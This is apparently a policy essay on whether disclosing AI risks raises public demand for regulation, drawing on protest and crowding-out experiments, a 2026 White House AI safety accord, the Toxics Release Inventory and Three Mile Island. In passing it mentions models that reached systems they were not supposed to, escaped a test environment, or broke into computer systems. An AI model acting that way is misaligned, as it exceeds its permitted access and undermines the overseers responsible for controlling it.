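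These experiments don't directly test coordination theory, because donating to WWF or flying less does some good even if nobody else does it. People therefore have no strong reason to change their decision when they learn about others. Learning about others should matter more for a march or a campaign for a law, where a few people acting alone will achieve nothing. The size of the error may also matter. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on corrections as mixed but say that corrections tend to work best where the gap between belief and reality is large. In the 11-country study, climate believers' estimates were at most 14.5 points too low on average, compared with errors of 23 to 37 points in Sparkman and colleagues' survey.

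### Do people misjudge support for AI rules?

No published survey appears to measure what people think others believe about AI rules. Battiston and colleagues came closest when they asked participants in their follow-up survey which of the three petitions most people would sign. Participants mostly named the balanced petition or the one to protect workers. Even people who preferred the petition to promote AI correctly expected it to be unpopular.

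People can therefore recognize that the public is wary of AI. But the question was only about which petition would do best, so someone could choose correctly and still believe that hardly anyone cares enough to support a law.

Americans may underestimate support for AI rules. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two-thirds thought the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. On many other issues, the parties are 65 points or more apart. Democrats and Republicans who are used to such divisions might both assume that Republicans oppose AI rules. Opinion about AI may also be changing faster than people's beliefs about what others think.

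But opposition to AI is often easy to see. The Annenberg survey found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them, and people who live near a proposed site have probably noticed the anger. Those who see a lot of it might even overestimate how many of their neighbors want rules for AI models.

One survey could settle whether people underestimate public support for a specific rule by asking them whether they support it and then what percentage of the public they think does. Until somebody runs that survey, campaigners who say that most people support regulation but don't realize they are in the majority are guessing about what people realize.

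### When a big crowd keeps people at home

Suppose people underestimate support for AI rules, and a campaign convinces them that many others are ready to march. If marching is a coordination game, in which people are more willing to join when they expect others to, turnout should rise. But people might instead stay home because they think the march will succeed without them. Economists call this free-riding, and it can also lead one advocacy group to leave the lobbying to another.

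Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested which response is stronger. Every July 1, supporters of democracy in Hong Kong marched against the growing power of the Chinese Communist Party. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many of the other students surveyed they thought were planning to. Students earned a small bonus for accurate guesses.

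About 17 percent of the students planned to march. Students' average guess of this share was about 16 percent, but individual guesses varied widely. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students the true figure. This gave those who had guessed too low reason to expect more marchers, and those who had guessed too high reason to expect fewer. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

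The students believed the information. Compared with similar students who weren't told, those who had guessed too low raised their forecast of actual turnout among the participants by about 4.5 points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. Students who raised their forecast were then less likely to march themselves, and those who lowered it were more likely to. The table gives the number who marched, calculated from the published percentages.

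| | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Had guessed too low** | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| **Had guessed too high** | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to go to the march if they learned that it would be bigger than they had thought, and more likely to go if they learned that it would be smaller. This is what free-riding predicts, whereas in a coordination game they would have done the opposite.

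Students in the experiment who expected a high turnout were more likely to plan to march themselves (26 percent compared with 14 percent). A likely explanation is that students who wanted to march assumed others felt the same. Without the experiment, one might have concluded instead from this correlation that expecting a crowd makes people want to join it.

Cantoni and colleagues relied on students to report whether they had marched, so they checked whether students would answer sensitive questions honestly. They asked some students directly about their political opinions, and asked others only how many items on a list they agreed with, which hid their answer to any single item. The two methods gave similar results, even when the question was about supporting Hong Kong's independence, which is more extreme than joining a legal march. Only support for violence was noticeably higher when students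 could hide it.

The small number of marchers is a more serious weakness. Only 37 of the 1,234 students went, and the clearest effect depends heavily on the single marcher among the 113 who had guessed too high and weren't told the truth. If four more of them had gone, the difference in that row would have shrunk from 6.4 points to 2.8. Cantoni and colleagues randomly reassigned the students 10,000 times and found that chance would seldom produce so large a difference. The students who had guessed too low are a separate group, and their result supports the same conclusion, although it is only borderline. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly believable, but there were too few marchers for a believable estimate of its size.

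### When people join in and when they hold back

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why the students held back from a larger march. They may have thought it had enough people without them. They believed a bigger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And some may have wanted to show how committed they were, which is easier in a small crowd. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be low had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did.

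The last reason seems especially plausible. One student makes almost no difference to a march of tens of thousands, so a change of a few points in expected turnout probably wouldn't make them feel much more or less needed. But the size of the crowd does affect what attending signals about them.

Evidence from other places suggests that people are more likely to join a protest if they expect others to. Cantoni and colleagues mention studies in which an online social network increased protest in Russia, mobile phones increased it in Africa, and Chilean students were more likely to protest when their peers did. But in those cases people may also have learned where and when to protest, or how bad things were, whereas the Hong Kong experiment changed only what students believed about turnout.

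For petitions, too, early support seems to attract more. Battiston and colleagues cite a field experiment on Change.org which showed that the number of existing signatures affects how well a petition does. Signing takes only a minute, so people save little time by leaving it to others, but signing a petition with few names looks pointless.

Cantoni and colleagues expect free-riding mainly in long-running movements and where the government allows some protest. There, someone who misses this year's march can go next year, and the movement will survive. They expect people to join when a single protest will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat, because a half-hearted attempt could be the last.

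A campaign for AI rules in a democracy is more like the Hong Kong marches in that it will probably go on for years, with many marches and petitions, and no single one is likely to decide the outcome. Supporters who hear that the next march will be huge may feel free to skip it. But fear of a crackdown should matter much less than in Hong Kong, so supporters would have one less reason to avoid a large crowd.

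A close vote on a bill is different. If supporters know that a few undecided legislators are counting letters, and that the vote won't come again for years, each has more reason to write when they expect others to write too. If they hear that the bill is certain to pass, they are again tempted to leave the effort to others. News that many others support AI rules could therefore prompt people to act if they had thought the cause was hopeless, but lead others to stop because they now think it will succeed without them.

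## Do voluntary measures by companies reduce the demand for a law?

People who worry about AI may also stop pressing for a law if voluntary action by companies seems to make one unnecessary. Researchers call this crowding out.

AI disclosures are especially likely to have this effect, because the company that reveals a danger is often the one that looked for it. Readers of OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, for example, could learn both that the model was dangerous and that the company had tested for the danger. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's terms, the danger makes the status quo look worse and the testing makes it look better. A reader who is more impressed by the testing than alarmed by the danger may want a law less than before.

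### Promises in place of a ban

The most detailed evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The voters were 1,708 American adults. The activists were 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, which protects birds, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change. The 923 officials worked at every level of government, but about three-quarters were local.

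Participants read the main arguments for and against a strict law, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, and gave their opinion of the law. They then imagined that tuna companies had voluntarily agreed to stop fishing in some of the waters where the fish live, and gave their opinion again. The researchers varied whether all the companies or only half had agreed, and whether they gave up 40 or 20 percent of the waters. Other questions concerned fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides, plastic packaging and wind turbines.

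All the voluntary measures fell well short of the law. For example, insecticide makers facing a ban offered farmers free safety training in the modest version, and in the far-reaching version they also stopped selling to farmers whose crops attract bees. Carmakers facing a requirement of 60 miles per gallon promised 40 in the modest version, a level Malhotra and colleagues considered similar to the existing federal standard.

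The table shows how much each kind of measure changed support for the law on a 0-to-100 scale, averaged over the three issues each person considered.

| Voluntary measure | Audubon supporters | Petition signers | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All companies, far-reaching** | −20 | −18 | −12 |
| **All companies, modest** | −14 | −11 | −9 |
| **Half the companies, far-reaching** | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| **Half the companies, modest** | −2 | 0 | 0 |

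When every company took part, modest measures had roughly 60 to 80 percent of the effect of far-reaching ones. An industry could therefore weaken support for a strict law with only modest measures. When only half the companies took part, support barely changed, even if those companies took far-reaching measures.

Voters also cared about how many companies joined, but did not distinguish between modest and far-reaching measures. Activists distinguished between them the most, perhaps because they knew more about the issues.

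In a later experiment, Malhotra and colleagues asked 608 other officials about several levels of participation. Support for the law fell by about 3 points when half the companies joined, 5 points when three-quarters did, 8 points at 95 percent and 13 points when all of them did. The last 5 percent of companies made as much difference as the 45 percent before them. Perhaps even a single holdout makes people think the problem needs a law.

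In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that voluntary measures reduced demand only when nearly all companies joined. The published version makes the weaker claim that the effect was strongest when all companies joined, which fits the data better. Most answers came from people who had already considered another scenario, and participation by half an industry may look unimpressive to someone who has just imagined full participation.

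Answers to the first scenario each person saw, on their first issue, avoid this problem. Among Audubon supporters, participation by half the companies lowered support by 6 to 8 points in these answers, and full participation lowered it by 17 to 19 points. Among officials, the drops were 4 and 9 points. These estimates are less precise because they rest on fewer answers. But people outside an experiment rarely get to compare a partial agreement with a complete one, so their reactions may be closer to these first answers.

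Asking people the same question before and after a scenario might also prompt them to change their answer. To check this, the researchers recruited about 4,000 more Americans in 2018 and asked half of them for their opinion only once. The results were nearly the same.

A more serious limitation is that the promises were imaginary. Participants had to suppose that companies were taking the voluntary steps, so they had no reason to wonder whether the companies would cheat. People can doubt a real promise, and the experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain if they did. The experiments also measured opinions of a law, not whether the activists would do less to get it passed.

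### When companies' example helps a law

Voluntary action can also increase the demand for a law. Suppose a supermarket chain announces that it will sell only eggs from cage-free hens. Some shoppers will conclude that the market will protect hens without a law. Others may never have thought about how hens live, and the announcement may convince them that a law is needed.

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) report two studies showing that announced changes in corporate practice can increase public support for legislation, but that the effect depends on people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements to win public support.

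Both sets of results may be right, because they concern different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require the practices companies had already adopted. If large supermarkets already sell only cage-free eggs, a law requiring them looks affordable, and it would also bind the companies that haven't switched. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the law went much further than the companies had. A promise to stop fishing in a fifth of the tuna's waters doesn't show that the industry could survive a ban, and it makes the ban seem less urgent.

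The experiments also differed in how much people could learn about the problem. Everyone in the tuna experiment had just read that the fish were scarce, so the companies' promise couldn't alert them to the shortage. An announcement in the news can reach people who had never heard of the problem. Crowding out should therefore be strongest on issues that people already know about, while voluntary action on an obscure issue could put it on the public agenda.

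Politics might matter because people trust different sources. For example, a company's endorsement could reassure someone who normally suspects that regulation is bad for business, but do little for someone who distrusts the company. None of these explanations has direct support, since neither study varied the strictness of the law while keeping the voluntary measure the same.

### Why companies volunteer

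In a 2019 article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explained that a company may do more than the rules require in order to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

A simple calculation shows when this pays. Let L be what a law would cost a company, and let v be the smaller cost of voluntary measures. The chance of a law is p if the company does nothing and q if it volunteers. A company that volunteers pays v for certain, plus the remaining L − v if the law passes anyway. Volunteering is therefore cheaper if

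v + q(L − v) < pL

Suppose a law would cost a company $10 million and voluntary measures would cost $4 million, which would count toward the cost of complying if the law passed. If volunteering cuts the chance of a law from 60 to 10 percent, the expected cost falls from $6 million to $4.6 million. If it cuts the chance only to 50 percent, the expected cost rises to $7 million. And if the chance of a law was only 30 percent at the start, doing nothing costs $3 million on average, less than the voluntary measures alone. A company with no other motive will therefore volunteer only if a law is a real threat and volunteering is likely to prevent it.

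Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, analyze a version of this problem in which activists can also boycott the company. If there is no active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. The option of self-regulation then helps activists and hurts companies, because activists can get a result without the government. If there is an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to forestall government regulation, and the option helps companies and hurts activists.

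In one model, self-regulation saves the cost of administering public rules but also causes delay. Government and companies are in a war of attrition, where the government may put off a law in the hope that companies will act first, while companies wait in the hope that no law will ever come.

In an earlier version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad found that a boycott by activists makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator and public regulation more likely when there is one. By the same logic, a campaign against AI companies would tend to produce more voluntary promises if the government seemed unwilling to regulate, even if the campaigners wanted a law.

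An industry also has a free-rider problem. All AI companies would benefit if demand for a strict law faded, but each would prefer its competitors to pay for the safeguards. The experiments on officials suggest that companies are least tempted to hold out when almost all the others have joined, because a single holdout could then spoil much of the effect. Each company would have reason to join if it were confident that all the others would, and a public signing ceremony is one way to give them that confidence.

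### What Americans think of AI companies' motives

Voluntary measures may reassure people less if they know that companies adopt them to avoid a law. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults why AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry. Nine percent thought the main purpose was to protect the public, while 43 percent thought it was to benefit the companies by favoring established firms and blocking competition. Another 15 percent thought the two motives were equally important, and 33 percent weren't sure.

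The suspicion is plausible. Dana and Nadler mention research on firms that adopt costly measures because they hope to trigger tougher regulation, which would raise their rivals' costs. Such a company would want its voluntary measures to increase demand for a law. The 43 percent may therefore distrust both the promises AI companies make and the laws they support.

Verasight asked about proposed regulations, not voluntary safeguards, so those answers show only indirectly how people would respond to companies' promises. Other answers in the survey suggest that few Americans want to leave safety to the companies. In disputes over AI safety, 49 percent thought the government should generally have the final say, while 15 percent preferred the companies. On whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30 percent trusted the government more and 14 percent trusted Anthropic more, though most people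 said they didn't know enough about the case.

According to Verasight, 89 percent of Americans supported requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89 percent supported requiring an independent review before release. 81 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a system that posed a risk. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, since respondents could only support or oppose each rule, with no "not sure" option.

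They also don't show how many people would settle for voluntary reviews, because the survey didn't include that option. Someone who supports required reviews may mainly want the reviews to happen, and may lose interest in the requirement once companies promise to arrange them. Someone else may want the requirement because they don't trust companies to keep a promise, and would probably still support it after companies announced a voluntary program. Both would have given the same answer in June.

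An experiment could tell them apart by describing such a program to half of the participants and then asking all of them whether they support a law. It would be most informative if it used a real program that companies might not comply with.

### The White House accord

AI companies made this kind of promise in September 2026. After a White House meeting on September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced AI. The executives, including Amodei and Zuckerberg, came from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they were not supposed to.

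The accord's text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
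- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They left open the possibility of turning the four steps into laws or regulations "over time".

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord presents its four steps as a way to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But the steps don't include publishing the audits. The auditors report to the board's committee, so people may know that a company has an auditor without knowing what the auditor found.

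Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it creates no legal duty, penalty or certification process, and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't specify what auditors must test. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press report on the meeting, quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and Amodei saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

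The promises may still have some legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might be able to punish a company that broke a public commitment. Cato, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, approves of the accord partly because it hopes for some crowding out, in which the accord might calm some of the concerns behind calls for more rules.

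Seven companies had already made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust to the Biden administration in July 2023. The administration planned to follow them with an executive order and to pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Three years later, the United States was staying with self-regulation, Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

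### Did enough companies sign?

The environmental experiments suggest that the accord's effect on demand for a law should depend on whether people think the whole industry has joined. Applying this finding to AI is an inference, since participants were judging hypothetical promises about tuna and cars. Whether the whole industry has joined also depends on which companies are counted as part of it.

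The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment and that this should give people more confidence. Someone who accepts that description would think participation was complete, although it counts only the leading American developers.

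Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* instead emphasized how few had signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had joined the 2023 commitments. No Chinese company signed either, although 31 percent of the Americans in Verasight's survey had heard of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

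Product use is another measure of participation. Among Americans who had used an AI tool in the month before Verasight's survey, about 89 percent used a signatory's tool most often. Most of the rest mainly used Microsoft's Copilot.

If the public responded to the accord as the 608 officials responded to environmental promises, 89 percent participation would lower support for a strict law by between 5 and 8 points on the 100-point scale. Support would fall by about 13 points among people who believed that every company had joined. With full participation, the share of officials who favored the law fell by 11 percentage points. If the share of Americans who favor letting the government block dangerous AI systems fell by the same amount, it would still be about 70 percent.

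The true effect could easily be smaller. The officials had no reason to doubt the imaginary promises, whereas many Americans already distrust AI companies' motives. Trump's signature may also divide people, as political orientation did in Dana and Nadler's studies. Verasight's survey included an experiment that described a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 69 percent when the sponsor was "a Senator" and 64 percent when the sponsor was Senator Bernie Sanders. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a well-known politician's name can put some people off an AI policy.

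The effect probably also depends on the law. The accord might help a bill that only made its four steps compulsory. The largest developers have already agreed to those steps, so they would find it awkward to call them unworkable, and a law would extend them to Microsoft, Amazon and anyone else who hasn't signed. A bill that let the government block a model's release would go well beyond the accord, much as a ban on tuna goes beyond a promise to fish in fewer places. If the accord reduces demand for any bill, it is more likely to be a stricter one like this.

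A drop in support among activists might matter more than a modest drop among the public. In the environmental experiments, activists' support fell further than officials' when every company took part. But activists also paid the most attention to how much companies had promised. People who follow AI closely may notice that the accord has no penalties or published audits, and keep asking for a law after others have stopped.

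## What happened when other industries' risks were made public?

AI disclosures are too recent to show whether the demand for regulation they create lasts or leads to binding rules. Two older American cases can be followed over decades. One is the Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories have published their pollution figures since the late 1980s. The other is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the event behind the phrase "Three Mile Island for AI".

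### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed more than 2,000 people. The next year, a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious leak. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* traces the inventory to public concern over these events. Sandy Buchanan of the campaign group Ohio Citizen Action recalls that campaigners delivered more than a million petition signatures to Congress in the fall of 1985. That December, the House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 to make companies report their emissions publicly.

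Congress passed the final law in 1986. It applied to manufacturing plants with at least 10 employees that handled more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. Each plant had to report every year how many pounds of each chemical it released into the air, water and land, and the EPA could fine plants that didn't report. But the law didn't require plants to release less, according to the law review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*.

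EPA (1989) announced the first totals in April 1989, reporting that factories had released or sent away about 22.5 billion pounds of the listed chemicals in 1987. About 40 percent of that was sodium sulfate in water, which EPA had already proposed to take off the list because it does no significant harm. EPA's head, William Reilly, warned that "release does not equal exposure". Residents learned how much their local plant emitted in a year, but they couldn't tell how dangerous that was because the reports didn't show how concentrated a chemical was in a particular place or how many people had come into contact with it.

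Journalists and investors still treated the figures as news. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that reporters were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions. The companies in the study lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day EPA released the detailed data in June 1989. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The losses show that investors learned something new from the figures, but not that they disapproved of pollution, since they may have feared lawsuits or new rules.

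The evidence on how ordinary residents respond to disclosure is mixed. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer found little correlation between reported emissions and home prices in Massachusetts, which suggests that home buyers largely ignored the figures. Nicholas Sanders, however, found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution after new industries began reporting their emissions.

A small number of organized people used the data heavily. EPA's *A Real Public Role* estimates that 1,500 community groups used it to press factories and local governments for cuts. Some also campaigned for laws, and EPA credits them with a Massachusetts law on reducing the use of toxic chemicals and a right-to-know measure in Eugene, Oregon. EPA also lists California's Proposition 65, but voters approved that in 1986, before any factory had reported, so the agency may have overstated the inventory's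 influence.

### Did publication replace binding limits?

According to EPA, manufacturers' emissions fell by 46 percent over the program's first 12 years. It is hard to establish whether disclosure caused the drop, because other pollution rules changed during the same years and most large manufacturers had to report, which leaves few similar factories for comparison. Many people have nonetheless credited publicity alone. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* examines whether disclosure caused the reductions at petroleum refineries.

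If publicity was working, Congress had less reason to impose limits. EPA also used the figures to get voluntary cuts, which might have weakened demand for a law. It negotiated 80 percent reductions in toxic air emissions from the 40 worst plants. Grayson (1992), in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*, describes another voluntary program, which aimed to cut releases of 17 chemicals 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995.

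But binding limits on air pollution followed anyway. In March 1989, Dean and Burke (1989) used the new data in a report for the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, and called federal regulation of toxic air pollutants "a total failure". Three weeks later Reilly said, "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act." EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* announced the deal with the 40 plants and also urged Congress to pass the new act quickly. Congress passed it in 1990, requiring emission limits for 189 toxic air pollutants.

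The inventory was only part of the reason for the 1990 act. The act also dealt with acid rain and smog, which the inventory doesn't cover, and the Bush administration was already planning a bill when the first totals were published. The figures probably mattered most for the part of the act on toxic air pollutants, where they gave campaigners and the government the same evidence that existing rules had failed.

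The inventory also gave people some evidence about the alternative, strict limits. When 40 of the dirtiest plants agree to cut their emissions by 80 percent, it becomes harder to argue that a law requiring large cuts would be unworkable. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's terms, the data made the status quo look worse and the cuts made the alternative look better, so both should have increased demand for a law.

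Groups in different towns could look up the same figures and knew that others could too, but nobody seems to have measured whether this changed what they expected their neighbors to do. The largest show of public support, the million signatures, came before there was any data to share.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The instruments showed it as closed, so the operators didn't realize the reactor was losing cooling water, and part of the core melted. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

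Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had disclosed difficulties at the reactor in weekly press releases. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that local journalists did not follow up on the releases and often didn't understand them. Famous cases can make disclosure look more powerful than it is, because few people remember the disclosures that drew little attention.

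The company was slow to confirm bad news during the accident, and within three days it had lost credibility with officials and the press. The commission also found that, overall, the media quoted more reassuring statements than alarming ones, so frightening coverage alone doesn't explain the fall in public support for nuclear power.

Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 polls from the nine months after the accident. The best record comes from the pollster Harris, which repeatedly asked Americans whether they favored building more nuclear plants. The table shows supporters' lead over opponents.

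| Time of poll | Supporters' lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October–November 1979, around the Kemeny report | Below 0 in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

The second drop helps separate the effect of disclosure from that of the accident. In October, the Kemeny Commission published a report criticizing the NRC, and there had been no second meltdown. Supporters' lead fell by at least 19 points from its August level, compared with 25 points after the accident. The report may therefore have moved opinion nearly as much as the accident did. This is a single series of polls, though, and other news that autumn could have contributed. The drop was also brief, since supporters were ahead again by January.

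### What the public learned from the accident

The Three Mile Island accident barely changed how dangerous Americans thought reactors were. In October 1978, 28 percent told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", and 30 percent did the week after the accident. They may instead have lost confidence in the people running the plants, since majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison of hiding the danger. The accident was also open to opposite interpretations. Supporters of nuclear power could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

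Some of the change came before the accident. By October 1978, Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 to 35 percent. Another pollster asked the same question soon after the accident and got almost the same result.

Support for restrictions depended heavily on the alternative. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered. But only 21 to 26 percent objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards, and no more than 20 percent wanted to close every plant permanently. In a poll of the Rocky Mountain states, 70 percent thought engineers could improve safety systems enough to prevent another such accident. The AI Policy Institute's poll also found that people preferred safeguards to a ban on data centers.

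Voters were similarly wary of costly measures. In September 1980, Maine voters rejected a ban on nuclear power by 59 to 41 percent. The ban would have closed a plant that supplied a third of the state's electricity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Maine voters swarm polls on A-plant closure issue*. Two months later, Missouri voters rejected, by 61 to 39 percent, a measure that would have stopped nuclear plants from operating until a permanent waste storage site had federal approval. Ballotpedia's *Nuclear issues on the ballot* lists three other 1980 measures that passed, in Montana, Oregon and Washington. These restricted radioactive waste or future plants, so voters could support them without losing electricity they already used.

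People living near Three Mile Island responded more strongly. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) studied four protest groups that residents formed after the accident. In a nonbinding 1982 referendum, three nearby counties voted two to one against restarting the plant's undamaged reactor. Nationally, the share of people who felt neutral about the antinuclear movement fell by 9 points, while the share who sympathized with it rose by only 4. News of the accident led more people to take sides, some for the movement and others against it.

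Success seems to have encouraged protesters. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that protests increased after companies canceled a reactor, even though there was then less to protest against. In the Hong Kong experiment, by contrast, students who expected a larger march were more likely to stay home. Learning that a movement can win may encourage people more than learning that it is large. But growing opposition could have caused both the cancellations and the later protests.

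### Which rules followed

After the accident, the NRC required better equipment and operator training, and put at least two inspectors at every site. The companies that run the plants had to report serious events to it immediately, and they now test their emergency plans several times a year. The NRC also began publishing regular reports on each plant's performance, so the accident led to more disclosure. The industry voluntarily set up its own policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but the NRC still imposed binding rules.

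Congress was more reluctant. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Matthew Kahn, 2007) lists the main House votes. In June 1979, the House rejected, by 235 to 147, a proposal to withhold operating licenses in states without an approved evacuation plan. On November 29, in the first votes after the very critical Kemeny report, it rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 to 135. The same day, it voted 217 to 161 to require the NRC to report which reactors complied with specific safety rules. The House was willing to require more information but not to pause new construction permits.

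Kahn found similar reluctance in 15 House votes that followed five disasters, including Bhopal, Three Mile Island and the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. On average, representatives were less likely to support the environmental side in these votes than in others, although liberal members from the Northeast became more likely to. Campaigners may have proposed stricter measures after a disaster because they knew the public was paying attention. If so, representatives could have opposed measures more often without becoming any less concerned about the environment.

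Public pressure may also do more to get a bill passed than to make it strict. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House voted 213 to 207 to remove the limit on what companies would pay for spills caused by negligence. The next day it rejected a very similar proposal 197 to 185, then passed the whole bill 375 to 5. In *Taxes, Torts, and the Toxics Release Inventory*, Hamilton (1997) studied votes on the law that created the inventory. One explanation he considered for such patterns is that legislators can serve different interests on technical amendments because few voters follow them.

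### How long opinion stayed changed

Nuclear power might have regained more support after 1980 without another accident. In the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa argues that Three Mile Island made Americans ambivalent and that the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 turned a large majority against nuclear power. In March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent favored it.

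A lawyer for Maine's antinuclear campaign predicted in 1980 that the more people learned about nuclear power, the less they would like it. That looked right for about 20 years. But Gallup (2019) found Americans evenly split on using nuclear energy, and Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61 percent were in favor in 2025. These polls asked about using nuclear energy, not building plants, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures. People remain warier of a plant near home, and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53 percent would oppose one in their area.

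The safety rules outlasted the public's alarm. The NRC describes the changes as permanent and still lists resident inspectors and regular emergency drills among them. Brief public pressure can therefore have lasting effects if a government turns it into rules in time. Distrust may have helped protect those rules, since *Nuclear reactions*, a review of polls after the accident, describes the public's record-low trust in the industry as a counterweight to companies' pressure for looser regulation.

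### Why AI may turn out differently

Factories report their emissions in pounds, so residents can compare a plant's figure with last year's or with the figure for a plant in the next town. AI developers test different models in different ways, and nobody can tell from a model's score on a hacking test how many people it will harm. The pollution figures were also a poor measure of danger, but they counted emissions that had already occurred in a known place.

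Harm from a factory or reactor also falls mainly on people who live nearby. They know that they and their neighbors are at risk, and they can easily meet to decide what to do, which makes it much easier to act together. Data centers can also harm people nearby, but harm from the models that run in them isn't concentrated in one place. A resident of Ohio and a resident of Oregon may be equally at risk from the same model and never find out that they share a concern.

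Whether an accident harms people may also affect how the public responds. Bhopal killed thousands of people, and Chernobyl killed more than 30 immediately and forced 135,000 from their homes. Three Mile Island injured nobody, and much of the public's initial reaction soon faded. An AI incident in which a model breaks into a computer system without hurting anyone is more like Three Mile Island than the other two.

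The most important difference between nuclear power and AI is probably that nuclear power already had a regulator. The NRC had the power to license reactors when the Three Mile Island accident happened, so it could tighten its rules while the House was voting down stricter proposals. No American agency licenses AI models. Supporters of similar rules for AI would first need Congress to create that power, which can take years, and public concern could fade in the meantime. After Three Mile Island, support for new plants regained nearly half of its loss within nine months.

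## How much of what AI developers know reaches the public?

Much of what AI developers learn about their models is not recorded anywhere outside the company, whereas anyone can look up the pollution that an American factory reports. A developer that finds a model has escaped its test environment can tell the public, tell a government agency in confidence, or tell nobody.

Only public disclosure can create common knowledge among citizens. A confidential report may alarm the officials who read it, but the people who would have to vote, write letters or march learn nothing from it about the danger or how their neighbors feel. But disclosure doesn't guarantee common knowledge. Most participants in the Engagious focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, although both companies had announced it.

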